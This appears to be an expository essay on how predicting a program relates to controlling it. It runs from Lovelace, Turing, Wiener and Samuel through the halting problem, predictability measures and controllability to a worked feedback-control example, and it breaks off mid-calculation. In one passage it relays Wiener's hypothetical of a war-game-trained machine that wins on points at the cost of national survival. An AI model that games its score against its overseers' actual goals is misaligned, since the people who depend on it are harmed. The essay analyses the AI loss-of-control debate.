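# Unpredictable Output and Lack of Control in Software Systems

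## The claim, the reply and the basic terms

Software developers regularly release programs whose exact output they cannot predict. Nobody can guess the next digit from a good random number generator, meteorologists have to run a weather model to learn its forecast, and a chatbot writes replies that nobody at the company behind it has read beforehand. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that nobody controls AI systems. Others think this conclusion is confused, because people wrote the software and chose its settings. The two sides disagree about how prediction relates to control, and versions of this disagreement go back to the 1840s, a century before electronic computers.

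The worried side reasons roughly as follows. Call this argument A:

1. To control a system is to make its output what one wants it to be.
2. Nobody can do that without predicting which output their choices will bring about.
3. So a system whose output nobody can predict is a system that nobody controls.

Ordinary cases make the argument persuasive. A driver steering a car knows roughly where it will go when she turns the wheel, and someone who turned the wheel with no idea where the car would go would hardly count as steering it.

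The reply, argument B, starts from how programs come about:

1. The makers of a program choose its code, its parameters and its inputs.
2. The code, the parameters and the inputs together fix the output.
3. So the makers control the output.

"Makers" here includes whoever sets up and runs the program, since the inputs often come from users. Argument B is based on the idea that nothing in the machine, beyond what people put into it, could change the output. Similarly, a person who lines up dominoes and pushes the first also knocks over the last, whether or not she predicted how it would fall.

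The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about the same unpredictable program. Either one of them has a false premise, or "control" has a different meaning in each.

### Code, parameters, state and seed

A small checkers (draughts) program can illustrate the terms. Its *code* is the list of instructions a programmer has written, which tell it to find every legal move, score each one and play the move with the highest score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the number of the program's pieces the move leaves safe from capture and the number of moves the program will have available next turn. The weights are the program's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If safe pieces have a weight of 3 and available moves a weight of 1, a move that leaves five pieces safe and four moves available scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 19. It beats a move that leaves three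 pieces safe and nine moves available, which scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 18. Lowering the first weight to 2 changes the scores to 14 and 15, so the program chooses the second move instead, even though its code hasn't changed.

The *input* is whatever comes in from outside, here the opponent's move. The *state* is everything the program holds in memory at a given moment, such as the position on the board and any record it keeps of earlier games. The *output* is the move it plays. One step of such a program has the form

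(output, next state) = F(parameters, state, input)

where F stands for the code.

A program is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same code, parameters, inputs and starting state. It can be deterministic even if nobody knows that output in advance. An output is *random* in the strict sense when these conditions together don't determine it, as when a program breaks ties between equally good moves by measuring electrical noise in a circuit. Most "random" numbers in everyday software are pseudorandom. A generator computes them from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. If the checkers program breaks its ties with such numbers, its play may look erratic to an opponent, but anyone who restarts it with the same seed and makes the same moves will get the same game.

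### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

Argument B goes back to the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, who in the early 1840s published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. She did not credit the engine with any power to create something new, and wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers often have her saying that a machine can do *only* what we order, though Alan Turing (1950) pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that her sentence does not contain the word "only". Halpern, defending the idea in The American Scholar, still heads part of his essay "Only what we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace's sentence means that the engine can carry out any procedure we can spell out for it, whereas the version with "only" means that it could never do anything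 else.

Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, did not hold the remark against Lovelace, since he thought she had seen no evidence that machines could learn. He argued against a sharper version of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He reported that machines surprised him "with great frequency" because he did too little calculation beforehand, or did it in a hurry and then forgot what he had assumed. A critic could object that such surprises came more from Turing's careless calculation than from the machine. His explanation of the mistake behind the claim has held up better. People wrongly assume that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. Someone can know every instruction in a program and still have to work out what the program will do.

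Turing had an example running on the computer at Manchester. The program used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict what it would return for a number they had not yet tried. The challenge concerns an observer who sees only the replies. Turing had the program and could get any answer by running it, so the example is much more relevant to what an outsider can infer than to what the programmer can find out.

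Programmers know less about the internal workings of a machine that learns. Turing proposed writing a fairly simple program, which he compared to a child's mind, and then educating it. Part of the teaching would use punishments, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and rewards, which would make it more likely to. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

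Turing also thought it wise to put a random element into a learning machine. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he expected a random search to work better than a systematic one when many behaviours would satisfy the teacher. So the maker might have good reason to add unpredictability on purpose.

Turing also addressed how learning could change a machine's rules when those rules should already cover everything it will ever do, including how it reacts to teaching. He answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes lesser rules that hold only temporarily. In the checkers program's terms, learning changes the parameters but not the code. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), a scholarly account of his thinking, argues that Turing never conceived of machine intelligence without a foundation in learning.

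### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People often took this belief to mean that they could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed the dangers.

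Wiener's counterexample was checkers. IBM had developed programs that scored each possible move by a set of weighted factors. A learning version would also stop playing from time to time, review the record of past games and look for the weights that best separated wins from losses and draws, then resume play with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer with tactics he might not have foreseen. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

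A lost game of checkers is weak support for that conclusion, since the programmer can still turn the machine off. Wiener's better argument was about time. He allowed that we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we build, but the machine works faster than we do, and our understanding may arrive long after it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signal about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information he needs to know that he should. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

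Wiener also worried about the goal itself. A machine that learned to direct a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The machine would not need a will for this to happen. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival ideas of what controlling technology means, identifies in Wiener's later writing the conditions under which a machine can learn to outplay its designer: the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion ranks them, and the machine can adjust its moves to score higher.

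Arthur Samuel wrote the IBM program. He started on it in the early 1950s, and according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* it began beating him quite early on. He was therefore well placed to judge whether he had lost control of it, and he thought he had not. In September 1960 he published a refutation in *Science*, which had carried Wiener's article in May. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which Samuel denies that a machine has a will and restates the principle Wiener had rejected, that apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Samuel says that any intentions the machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

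Samuel and Wiener had little reason to disagree about what the program did. Samuel asked where its play came from, and could trace it to his own rules, while Wiener asked whether the programmer could foresee the play and intervene in time. Both points apply to the owner of the bottle factory, who gave the order to maximise production himself and learned its effect too late.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) still held this view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he judged that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. The later piece comments on a 1952 paper in which Wiener himself was calm and attributed the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel based his verdict on how computing had developed by 1981, so it counts against Wiener's forecasts but does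 not affect his reasoning about speed and information.

### How a neural network gets its parameters

In the checkers program, a person chose the factors and learning adjusted only their weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind present-day chatbots, leaves much more to learning. It consists of many simple calculations arranged in layers. Each calculation multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes on a simple function of the total. A large network has billions of these weights, which begin as random numbers. Training then repeats the same cycle many times. The computer gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the difference as a single number, the loss L. For each weight w, it uses calculus to find the rate ∂L/∂w at which the loss would change if that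 weight changed slightly. It then replaces w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not pick the billions of values one by one. This is why PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains* uses the phrase "grown, not programmed" and describes the result as an opaque set of numbers rather than a readable set of rules. Chatbot developers commonly add another round of training, in which people's judgements of the answers guide changes to the weights, a descendant of Turing's rewards and punishments.

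### Who argues each side today

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy states the worry behind argument A in academic form. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take towards its goals. It offers a proof that any system smarter than every human is unpredictable in this sense, and treats unpredictability as a challenge for control. Yampolskiy is more careful than argument A, since he grants that people can often predict the outcome or the statistics, and he thinks safer AI is worth pursuing even if perfectly safe AI is impossible. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, is blunter. It says that "we can not predict" what AI models will be able to do as they grow, and that "we cannot control their behaviour".

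On the other side, the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy scholars, argues that humans choose AI's tasks, set its objectives and can switch the machines off. Its co-founder Milton Mueller also says that people can reprogram a faulty machine. A related argument holds that control of a language model comes from access to its weights. The project concedes that an autonomous weapon can get "out of control" and kill people whom nobody meant to kill, much as a train or a car can. It attributes such cases to human error and holds the people who programmed and deployed the weapon responsible. In that argument, "control" concerns who is responsible for a result at least as much as whether anyone got the result they wanted.

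## What it means to predict a program's output

Argument A depends on the word "predicting". A claim about prediction is incomplete unless it includes who is predicting, in how much detail, how far ahead and with how much effort. Samuel could predict without any calculation that his checkers program would still be making legal moves an hour into a game. To predict which moves, he would have had to carry out the program's scoring by hand for every position up to that point and know his opponent's moves. A spectator who had never seen the code could not have carried out that scoring.

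### Three levels of prediction

A small program might sort the list 3 2 1 as follows. At each step it picks the left or right pair of neighbouring numbers, with equal probability, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It prints the list after every step and stops when the list is 1 2 3. One run might print 2 3 1, then 2 3 1 again, then 2 1 3 and finally 1 2 3.

*Exact prediction* means knowing the particular output, here the whole sequence of printed lists, before the program produces it. Someone who doesn't know which pairs the program will pick cannot do this, because even the first line could be 2 3 1 or 3 1 2.

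*Statistical prediction* means knowing how often each kind of output will occur, without knowing which will come next. For the sorting program, this takes a short calculation. The first step always makes a swap because both pairs start in the wrong order. After that, only one of the two pairs is in the wrong order until the program finishes, so each step has a one-in-two chance of making a swap. The program needs two more swaps, so a run takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 steps on average. The probability that it takes exactly n steps is (n − 2)/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n of 3 or more. A quarter of all runs take three steps, and a quarter take four.

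*Outcome prediction* means knowing the end result without knowing the steps that lead to it. The sorting program will finish with 1 2 3 unless it keeps picking pairs that are already in order. The starting list contains three wrongly ordered pairs (3 before 2, 3 before 1 and 2 before 1), and every swap corrects exactly one of them, so the list is sorted after three swaps. The chance that the program is still running after 20 steps is about 1 in 26,000. A programmer can therefore be almost certain of getting a sorted list, although she cannot predict the first line of output.

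*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field of its own, builds the predictor and the cost into its definition. It starts with a family of predictors F_b that stay within a budget b of computing power, memory, data or time. Each predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible results v, and a score S measures its error. The unpredictability Q is the smallest average error that any predictor in the family achieves:

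Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂, v)]

For a yes-or-no question, S can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability of "yes" and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the question is whether the next run of the sorting program will take exactly three steps, the best answer for someone who knows the code but not the picks is 1/4, and her average error is 1/4 × (3/4)² + 3/4 × (1/4)² = 0.1875. Someone who knows the picks in advance and has time to work through them has an error of 0. Q depends on who is predicting and with what resources, so the program has no single degree of unpredictability.

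### Determinism and what counts as an input

The sorting program is deterministic when its picks are pseudorandom, but a viewer who doesn't know the seed cannot predict the next line. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies software that runs physical machinery such as cars and aircraft. In *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (2016), he warned that determinism does not imply predictability.

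Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism belongs to models and not to physical systems. Software is itself a model. A C program describes what the electrons in a chip should do, but leaves out heat, energy and time. The chip can depart from that description, for example when an alpha particle flips a bit in memory (Lee, 2015, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Such errors are rare, and modern chips perform the same logical function billions of times per second for years without a fault.

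Whether a model is deterministic depends on what its author counts as an input. Lee gives the example of a C program that receives data while it runs. The arrival time may affect what the program does, so nobody can say whether the program is deterministic without first deciding whether that time is an input. The same problem arises if the sorting program takes its seed from the computer's clock. The same inputs always give the same output only if the clock reading counts as an input along with the list 3 2 1.

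The definition of behaviour matters just as much. Lee points out that in all widely used programming languages, whether a program runs correctly does not depend on how long it takes. Most programmers would therefore say that two runs behave the same if they print the same lists at different speeds, but an engineer who has to move an aircraft's control surfaces on time would say they behave differently.

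*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, treats determinism as an attribute of the systems that people model. The philosopher Stephen Kellert, quoted in *Kinds of Determinism in Science* (2019), agrees with Lee that it is an attribute of the models. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because under the survey's definition someone still has to decide what belongs to the state and the inputs. Programs whose parts run at the same time are a standard example of nondeterminism, since the order in which the parts finish can vary. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), Lee's forthcoming book attributes even this nondeterminism to the way people model such programs.

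Lee's argument is a problem for argument B, whose second premise is that the code, the parameters and the inputs together determine the output. For many programs, this is true only if the inputs include clock readings and the arrival times of messages. But the makers don't choose those, so the first premise, that the makers choose the inputs, is then false.

### Uncertainty that depends on the observer

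Uncertainty is *epistemic* if more knowledge would remove it, and *aleatory* if no amount of knowledge would. A colleague who has never seen the sorting program's code has epistemic uncertainty about the final list, which she can remove by reading the code. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates aleatory uncertainty with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even with unlimited computing power, the best possible predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every toss and has an average Brier score of 0.21.

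A precise enough measurement of a coin and the hand tossing it might reveal how the coin will land. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, therefore treats a probability as a measure of our uncertainty, not of randomness in the world. Bjorndahl (2018), in *The Epistemology of Nondeterminism*, defines nondeterminism by what an observer is able to measure, and compares a random number generator with a program that looks up the next entry in a database. A user may not know either output in advance, but she could have looked up the database entry, while nothing she was able to measure would have told her the random number. Only the generator counts as nondeterministic for her, and it would not count as such for a user whose instruments could read its internal state.

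Let f be the function that maps the machine's state x before the run to its state f(x) afterwards, and let each possible measurement correspond to the set of states it leaves open. The process is deterministic at x if, for every measurement V that an observer could make on f(x), she could have made a measurement U on x that guarantees it, so that f(U) ⊆ V. In other words, she could have learned before the run anything she could learn after it. This condition is also the mathematical definition of continuity at x. Bjorndahl's "deterministic" is therefore closer to "exactly predictable" than to its usual sense, since a pseudorandom generator with a hidden seed fails the test.

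Uncertainty about the sorting program's next pick can thus be epistemic for one person and aleatory for another. The programmer can look up the seed, so her uncertainty is epistemic. A viewer who can see only the screen has no way to work out the pick in advance, so he has to treat it like a coin toss.

Bjorndahl's definition doesn't account for how long a calculation takes. Under this definition, a person is able to know the output once she has measured the seed, even if working it out would take her a thousand years. Turing warned against a similar assumption, that a mind which learns a fact immediately learns all its consequences.

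### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some consequences of a program's code are beyond any general method of calculation. The best-known case is the *halting problem*, which is to write a program H that takes the code of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly answers whether P would eventually stop on x or run forever. No such program can exist. The result goes back to a paper that Turing published in 1936, and the usual proof works by contradiction. Suppose somebody had written H. She could then write a program D, which takes the code of a program P and does the following:

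1. D uses H to find out whether P stops when P's input is its own code.
2. If H answers "stops", D enters an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

She now runs D on D's own code. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a version of H that is always right.

The logician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others compute one that doesn't. For every non-trivial property, no program can decide correctly, for all programs, whether the function they compute has that property. One example is printing the word "fire" for at least one input. Suppose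 a program R could detect this property in every program. To learn whether a program P stops on input x, one could write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x without showing the result, and then prints "fire". Q prints the word exactly when P stops on x, so R's answer about Q would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as its length.

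Both results assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine with n bits of memory, a deterministic program that receives no further input must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, so in principle running it for that long would show which. This is impractical, because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but people can often settle the question for a particular program. If the sorting program alternates between the left and the right pair instead of picking at random, anyone can check that it stops after three steps. Programmers can also write code so that a property is easy to prove. If the last instruction before the output replaces every number above 100 with 100, the program will never output a number above 100, however obscure the rest of the code is. Tools that check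 software get around the theorems by sometimes returning "don't know".

For some other short programs, no one has been able to prove whether they always stop. One of them takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Mathematicians have conjectured since the 1930s that it stops for every starting number, but they have not found an accepted proof. The halting problem and Rice's theorem don't establish whether a given AI system is more like this program or the one with the limit of 100, so they don't show on their own that the system's behaviour is unpredictable.

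### When nothing is quicker than running the program

A program that is certain to stop can still be hard to predict, because predicting its output may take as much work as running it. Some programs do have a shortcut. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes about a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost immediately. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the halving and tripling program. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems a program can solve in a given amount of time cannot be solved by any program in much less, so a shortcut does not always exist.

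A short essay in Edge defines predicting an event as knowing a shortcut to its outcome, and argues that most processes have no shortcut. It concludes that every aspect of the world is fundamentally unpredictable, and then that "We can't predict and we can't control." The claim about prediction goes too far. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and a process may have a predictable outcome even when there is no shortcut to its exact course, as the sorting program does. The essay gives no separate argument for the claim about control, so it assumes the inference in argument A.

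Even without a shortcut, a developer can learn the output early by running a copy of the program before release with the same seed and inputs. The copy takes as many steps as the real run but starts sooner. This method fails when the inputs arrive only during the real run, as with messages that users have yet to write, or when the developer cannot copy the starting state accurately enough. In some deterministic systems, Runestone Academy's *Determinism* explains, inaccuracy in the starting state restricts prediction to short time scales.

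### How researchers define predictability for AI

People who use an AI system seldom need to know its exact words in advance, and they may want the words to surprise them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore focuses on how well someone can anticipate *validity indicators*, which are measurable results such as whether an answer is correct or safe, rather than exact outputs. In its opening illustration, six imaginary self-driving systems all score 62.5% on average. One does worse as the road becomes more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather could tell when to avoid them. Two others have no pattern that a simple formula captures, so the passenger could not tell when to avoid those.

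The predictor can be a person, the AI system itself or a separate program. The paper describes a test in which Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate how likely GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to succeed at a data-formatting task before anyone ran the model on it. The program did not predict the exact output. Rejecting the tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% of all tasks to 69.2% of those that remained. The test covered a narrow kind of task, and more than half of the failures still got through.

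The paper also describes predictability as essential for controlling AI, but acknowledges that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A good forecast may help users decide when to keep a system switched off, but it doesn't make the system work.

People's own forecasts are less reliable. According to the paper, human ratings of a question's difficulty predict language models' errors well, but people make poor use of this when they try to spot wrong answers. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system *feels* to its users. It has two statements for each of three facets: epistemic (whether users have seen enough of the system's responses), aleatory (whether its behaviour follows a consistent pattern) and effective (whether they can tell overall what it is likely to do). Users rate each statement from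 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

In the first of two studies, 200 online workers saw examples from an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the program was, and the scores differed between these versions as intended. The three facets were hard to separate (they correlated at about 0.88 to 0.90), so the researchers consider it reasonable to use the questionnaire as a single scale.

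The second study tested another 200 people on a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the individual words. Some participants got a version with random noise in the word scores. After seeing 20 examples, everyone predicted how the program would classify new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. Noise made the predictions significantly less accurate but had no significant effect on how predictable the program felt. The way the program explained its classifications affected how predictable it felt, but not how accurately people predicted them. The correlation between felt predictability and accuracy was only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a model that also included trust and other factors found a moderate link.

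Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants mistook their own sense of whether a review was positive for knowledge of the program. Participants had no such intuition about the imaginary shapes, which would explain why inconsistency did affect the ratings in the first study. The evidence is still thin. Only 25 people used each of the two noisy versions, so the study could have missed a modest drop in confidence, and the researchers chose a simple, transparent program over a language model.

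## What it means to control a program

Arguments A and B both end with a claim about control, but the word has a different meaning in each. In argument B it means *control of the settings*, which the makers of a program have because they choose its code, parameters and inputs. In argument A it means *control of the behaviour*, the power to make what the system does fall within a chosen range. The range may be as narrow as a single number or as wide as every legal move in checkers. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory lacked a third kind, *corrective control*, which is the power to notice unwanted behaviour and to stop, undo or change it in time.

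Someone can have one of these powers without the others. A person who sets every dial on an unfamiliar machine at random controls the settings but has hardly any control over the behaviour. A guard who has never touched the dials but can reach the power switch has corrective control if he can tell when something is going wrong.

### Developers, operators and users

Suppose a company hires out self-balancing electric scooters. The *developer* is the manufacturer, which wrote the balancing program and chose its parameters. The *operator* is the hire company, which can set a top speed and lock a scooter remotely. The *user* is the rider, who supplies inputs by leaning and steering. Each of them controls only some of the settings. Under Argument B, all three count as makers, so the argument can show at most that they control the scooter together, not that any one of them does.

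Who controls the behaviour depends on the range in question. The hire company can keep the scooter's speed below 20 km/h but cannot influence whether it turns left at the next corner. The rider decides that, but she cannot exceed the limit.

Corrective control also depends on time. In the scooter example, the people who can act fastest have the least power to change the program. If the scooter starts to pull to one side, the rider notices within a second and can step off, but she cannot repair the program. The hire company may find out some minutes later and can then lock the scooter. The manufacturer can correct the error in every scooter it has sold, though perhaps only after several weeks.

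Discussions of control often leave out the user. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* points out that Wiener's favourite fables, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, take the designer's point of view. It retells a pseudonymous security writer's story about Jessica, a composite of many real women, who is a teenager with an old second-hand laptop. She cannot afford antivirus software and has no time to learn about the free alternatives, and by the end someone is recording her through the camera, microphone and keyboard. She could change any setting on her laptop or switch it off, so in principle she controls the settings and can correct the problem. But like Wiener's operator, she lacks the information that would tell her to do so.

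### Reachable sets and controllability

Control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to steer systems, has exact terms for what inputs can and cannot achieve. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, restate the standard definitions so that they also cover systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as language models. Let x₀ be the starting state, U the set of available inputs and yₜ the output after t steps. The *reachable set* is

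R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

In words, it contains every output that some available series of t inputs can produce from that starting state. A system is *controllable* on a range of outputs Y′ if there is a number of steps t for which

Y′ ⊆ R(x₀, U, t) for every starting state x₀

This means that every output in the range is reachable wherever the system starts. (The formula in *GenCtrl* has an equals sign in place of ⊆, but in their explanation Cheng and colleagues require only that every starting state can reach every value in the range.)

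For example, a program might keep a running total to which the user may add 0 or 2 at each step. If the total starts at 0, the reachable set after three steps is {0, 2, 4, 6}, and if it starts at 1, the set is {1, 3, 5, 7}. No total is in both sets, so with 0 and 1 as possible starting states, the program isn't controllable on any range after three steps, or after any other number of steps. If the user may also add 1, the sets after three steps become {0, 1, …, 6} and {1, 2, …, 7}, and the program is controllable on the range from 1 to 6.

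A user who starts from 1 and can add only 0 or 2 can predict every total exactly, but she can never reach 4, because neither input can make an odd total even.

In other cases the input exists but is too hard to find in practice. For example, a lock might open only for a single 12-digit code. "Open" is in the lock's reachable set no matter who is using it, but a burglar who tries one code per second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all. The owner can open it at once because she can predict what her code will do. Cheng and colleagues deliberately leave aside how to choose the input and ask only what is possible. Controllability in their sense is therefore necessary for controlling the behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can.

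### Setting goals and achieving them

Much of the writing about AI and "loss of control" never defines control, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy whoever set it, so it has the same role as the range Y′. The definition excludes luck and things that would happen anyway. Someone who wins a lottery did not control the draw, because she could not win reliably. People can predict the sunrise but do not control it, because it would happen whatever they did.

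Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an *entity*, which may be a person, a company or even a research community. The entity must be able to set goals and replace them when they stop making sense. A tourist who refuses to leave his planned route in a traffic jam, and so misses his flight, fails at this. The entity also needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and senses again. It needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*, which means enough different responses to deal with whatever the environment does. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The goals of the parts must also fit the goal of the whole, as when a delivery company relies on its drivers wanting to arrive on time.

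An entity loses some control when any of these fails. Outdated information can cause a failure, as when a political party plans its campaign around a poll taken before a scandal.

In this account, a claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies who is in control and at what level. A delivery company does not decide how its drivers steer, but it can still get its parcels delivered. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

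The definition leaves the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to be settled in each context, so a person with modest goals can more easily count as being in control than an ambitious one. Chin and colleagues partly address this by treating someone who gives up at the first failure as having lost control. Prediction comes in through the control loop, although their definition doesn't mention it. They argue that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of the environment and must consider both the immediate and later effects of an intervention.

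Lee's essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) also centers on who is in control. Lee calls it absurd to think that all 7.8 billion people then alive collectively control anything, and asks whether "we" means Silicon Valley engineers, Wall Street investors or politicians. He compares developing technology to steering a car while the map changes in response to each turn. In his view, software engineers resemble a source of mutations in evolution, and their tools, programming languages and surrounding culture influence the result more than their deliberate decisions do. He concludes that "We never had control" and so cannot lose it, but that people can still nudge technology, as gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker.

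Lee is discussing the course of technology as a whole. An engineer may have very little influence over which software the world will use in ten years and still be able to keep a scooter below 20 km/h. The supertanker also counts against his conclusion, since a crew that reliably and gently nudges a ship into port is in control of it. Chin and colleagues reply similarly to two social theorists who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system. They think the disagreement is largely about framing, because the theorists recommend much the same methods that Chin and colleagues count as control.

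### Keeping an unpredictable scooter upright

The scooter's balancing program provides a test of argument A. Let x(t) be the scooter's forward lean in degrees at step t, with negative numbers for leaning backward, and let each step last a twentieth of a second. A scooter that has started to tip keeps tipping, so its lean grows by 20% per step unless the motor pushes back. The motor's correction is u(t). Bumps in the road add a random amount w(t), which averages 0, has a variance of 1 and does not depend on earlier bumps. (The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, indicates the size of a typical deviation.) This gives

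x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Real scooters follow such a simple rule only while the lean is small. The calculation would be the same if x were a number in a running program and u an input someone typed.

Suppose the scooter starts upright and the motor does nothing. Each step multiplies the variance of the lean by 1.2² = 1.44 and adds 1 for the new bump. After 20 steps, or one second, the variance is

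(1.44²⁰ − 1) / 0.44 ≈ 3,340

The standard deviation is then about 58 degrees, so a real scooter would already have fallen over.

If the program measures the lean at each step and sets u(t) = −1.2 x(t), the correction cancels the first term and leaves x(t+1) = w(t). The variance is now 1 at every step. Nobody can predict the next lean exactly, or even whether it will be forward or backward, because it depends entirely on a bump that hasn't happened yet. But if the bumps follow a normal distribution, the lean stays within 3 degrees at 99.7% of the steps. Without corrections, the chance that it is within 3 degrees after one second is about 4%.

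This is a counterexample to the second premise of argument A, that nobody can make an output what they want without predicting which output their choices will produce. The developer wants the scooter to stay nearly upright and achieves this without ever knowing how it will lean next. She relies on *feedback*, which means adjusting an input according to the result just observed. The program doesn't have to anticipate a bump, because it can measure its effect a twentieth of a second later and correct it then.

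The developer needs only a rough prediction of what a correction will do. She has to know which way the motor pushes and approximately how hard. If she makes the correction only half as strong, u(t) = −0.6 x(t), the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.6²) ≈ 1.56. Any correction between 0.2 and 2.2 times the lean, in the opposite direction, keeps the variance from growing without limit. If she gets the direction wrong and sets u(t) = +1.2 x(t), the lean more than doubles at each step.

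### When the observation is out of date

Feedback works less well when the observation is old. Suppose each measurement takes five steps, a quarter of a second, to reach the balancing program. At step t the program has only x(t−5), earlier measurements, and a record of its own corrections.

If the controller treats the old measurement as current, its correction u(t) = −1.2 x(t−5) pushes against a lean that may have reversed since, and the scooter swings further and further. With these numbers, no fixed multiple of the old measurement keeps the swings within bounds.

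Delay causes trouble even for a quantity that has no tendency to grow on its own. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) uses a theorem about a quantity that random noise pushes around while a controller continuously corrects it, with strength a, from a measurement τ seconds old. The quantity settles into a steady pattern only if

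0 < a < π/(2τ)

The correction strength has to stay below about 1.57 per second when the measurement is one second old, and below about 0.31 per second when it is five seconds old. A controller with older information has to correct more gently, so each disturbance lasts longer.

A better remedy is to predict the present from the past. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) shows, for two standard design methods, that an engineer can use the controller for the system without delay and replace the measurement with a prediction that looks ahead by the length of the delay. For the scooter, the program takes the lean from five steps ago, multiplies it by 1.2 and adds the correction it made at that step. It repeats this calculation for each later step until it reaches the present, then multiplies the predicted lean by −1.2 to get the new correction.

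The prediction leaves out the five bumps that have occurred since the measurement. By the time the correction takes effect, those bumps have grown, and a new one has arrived. The variance that remains is

1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + 1.44³ + 1.44⁴ + 1.44⁵ ≈ 18

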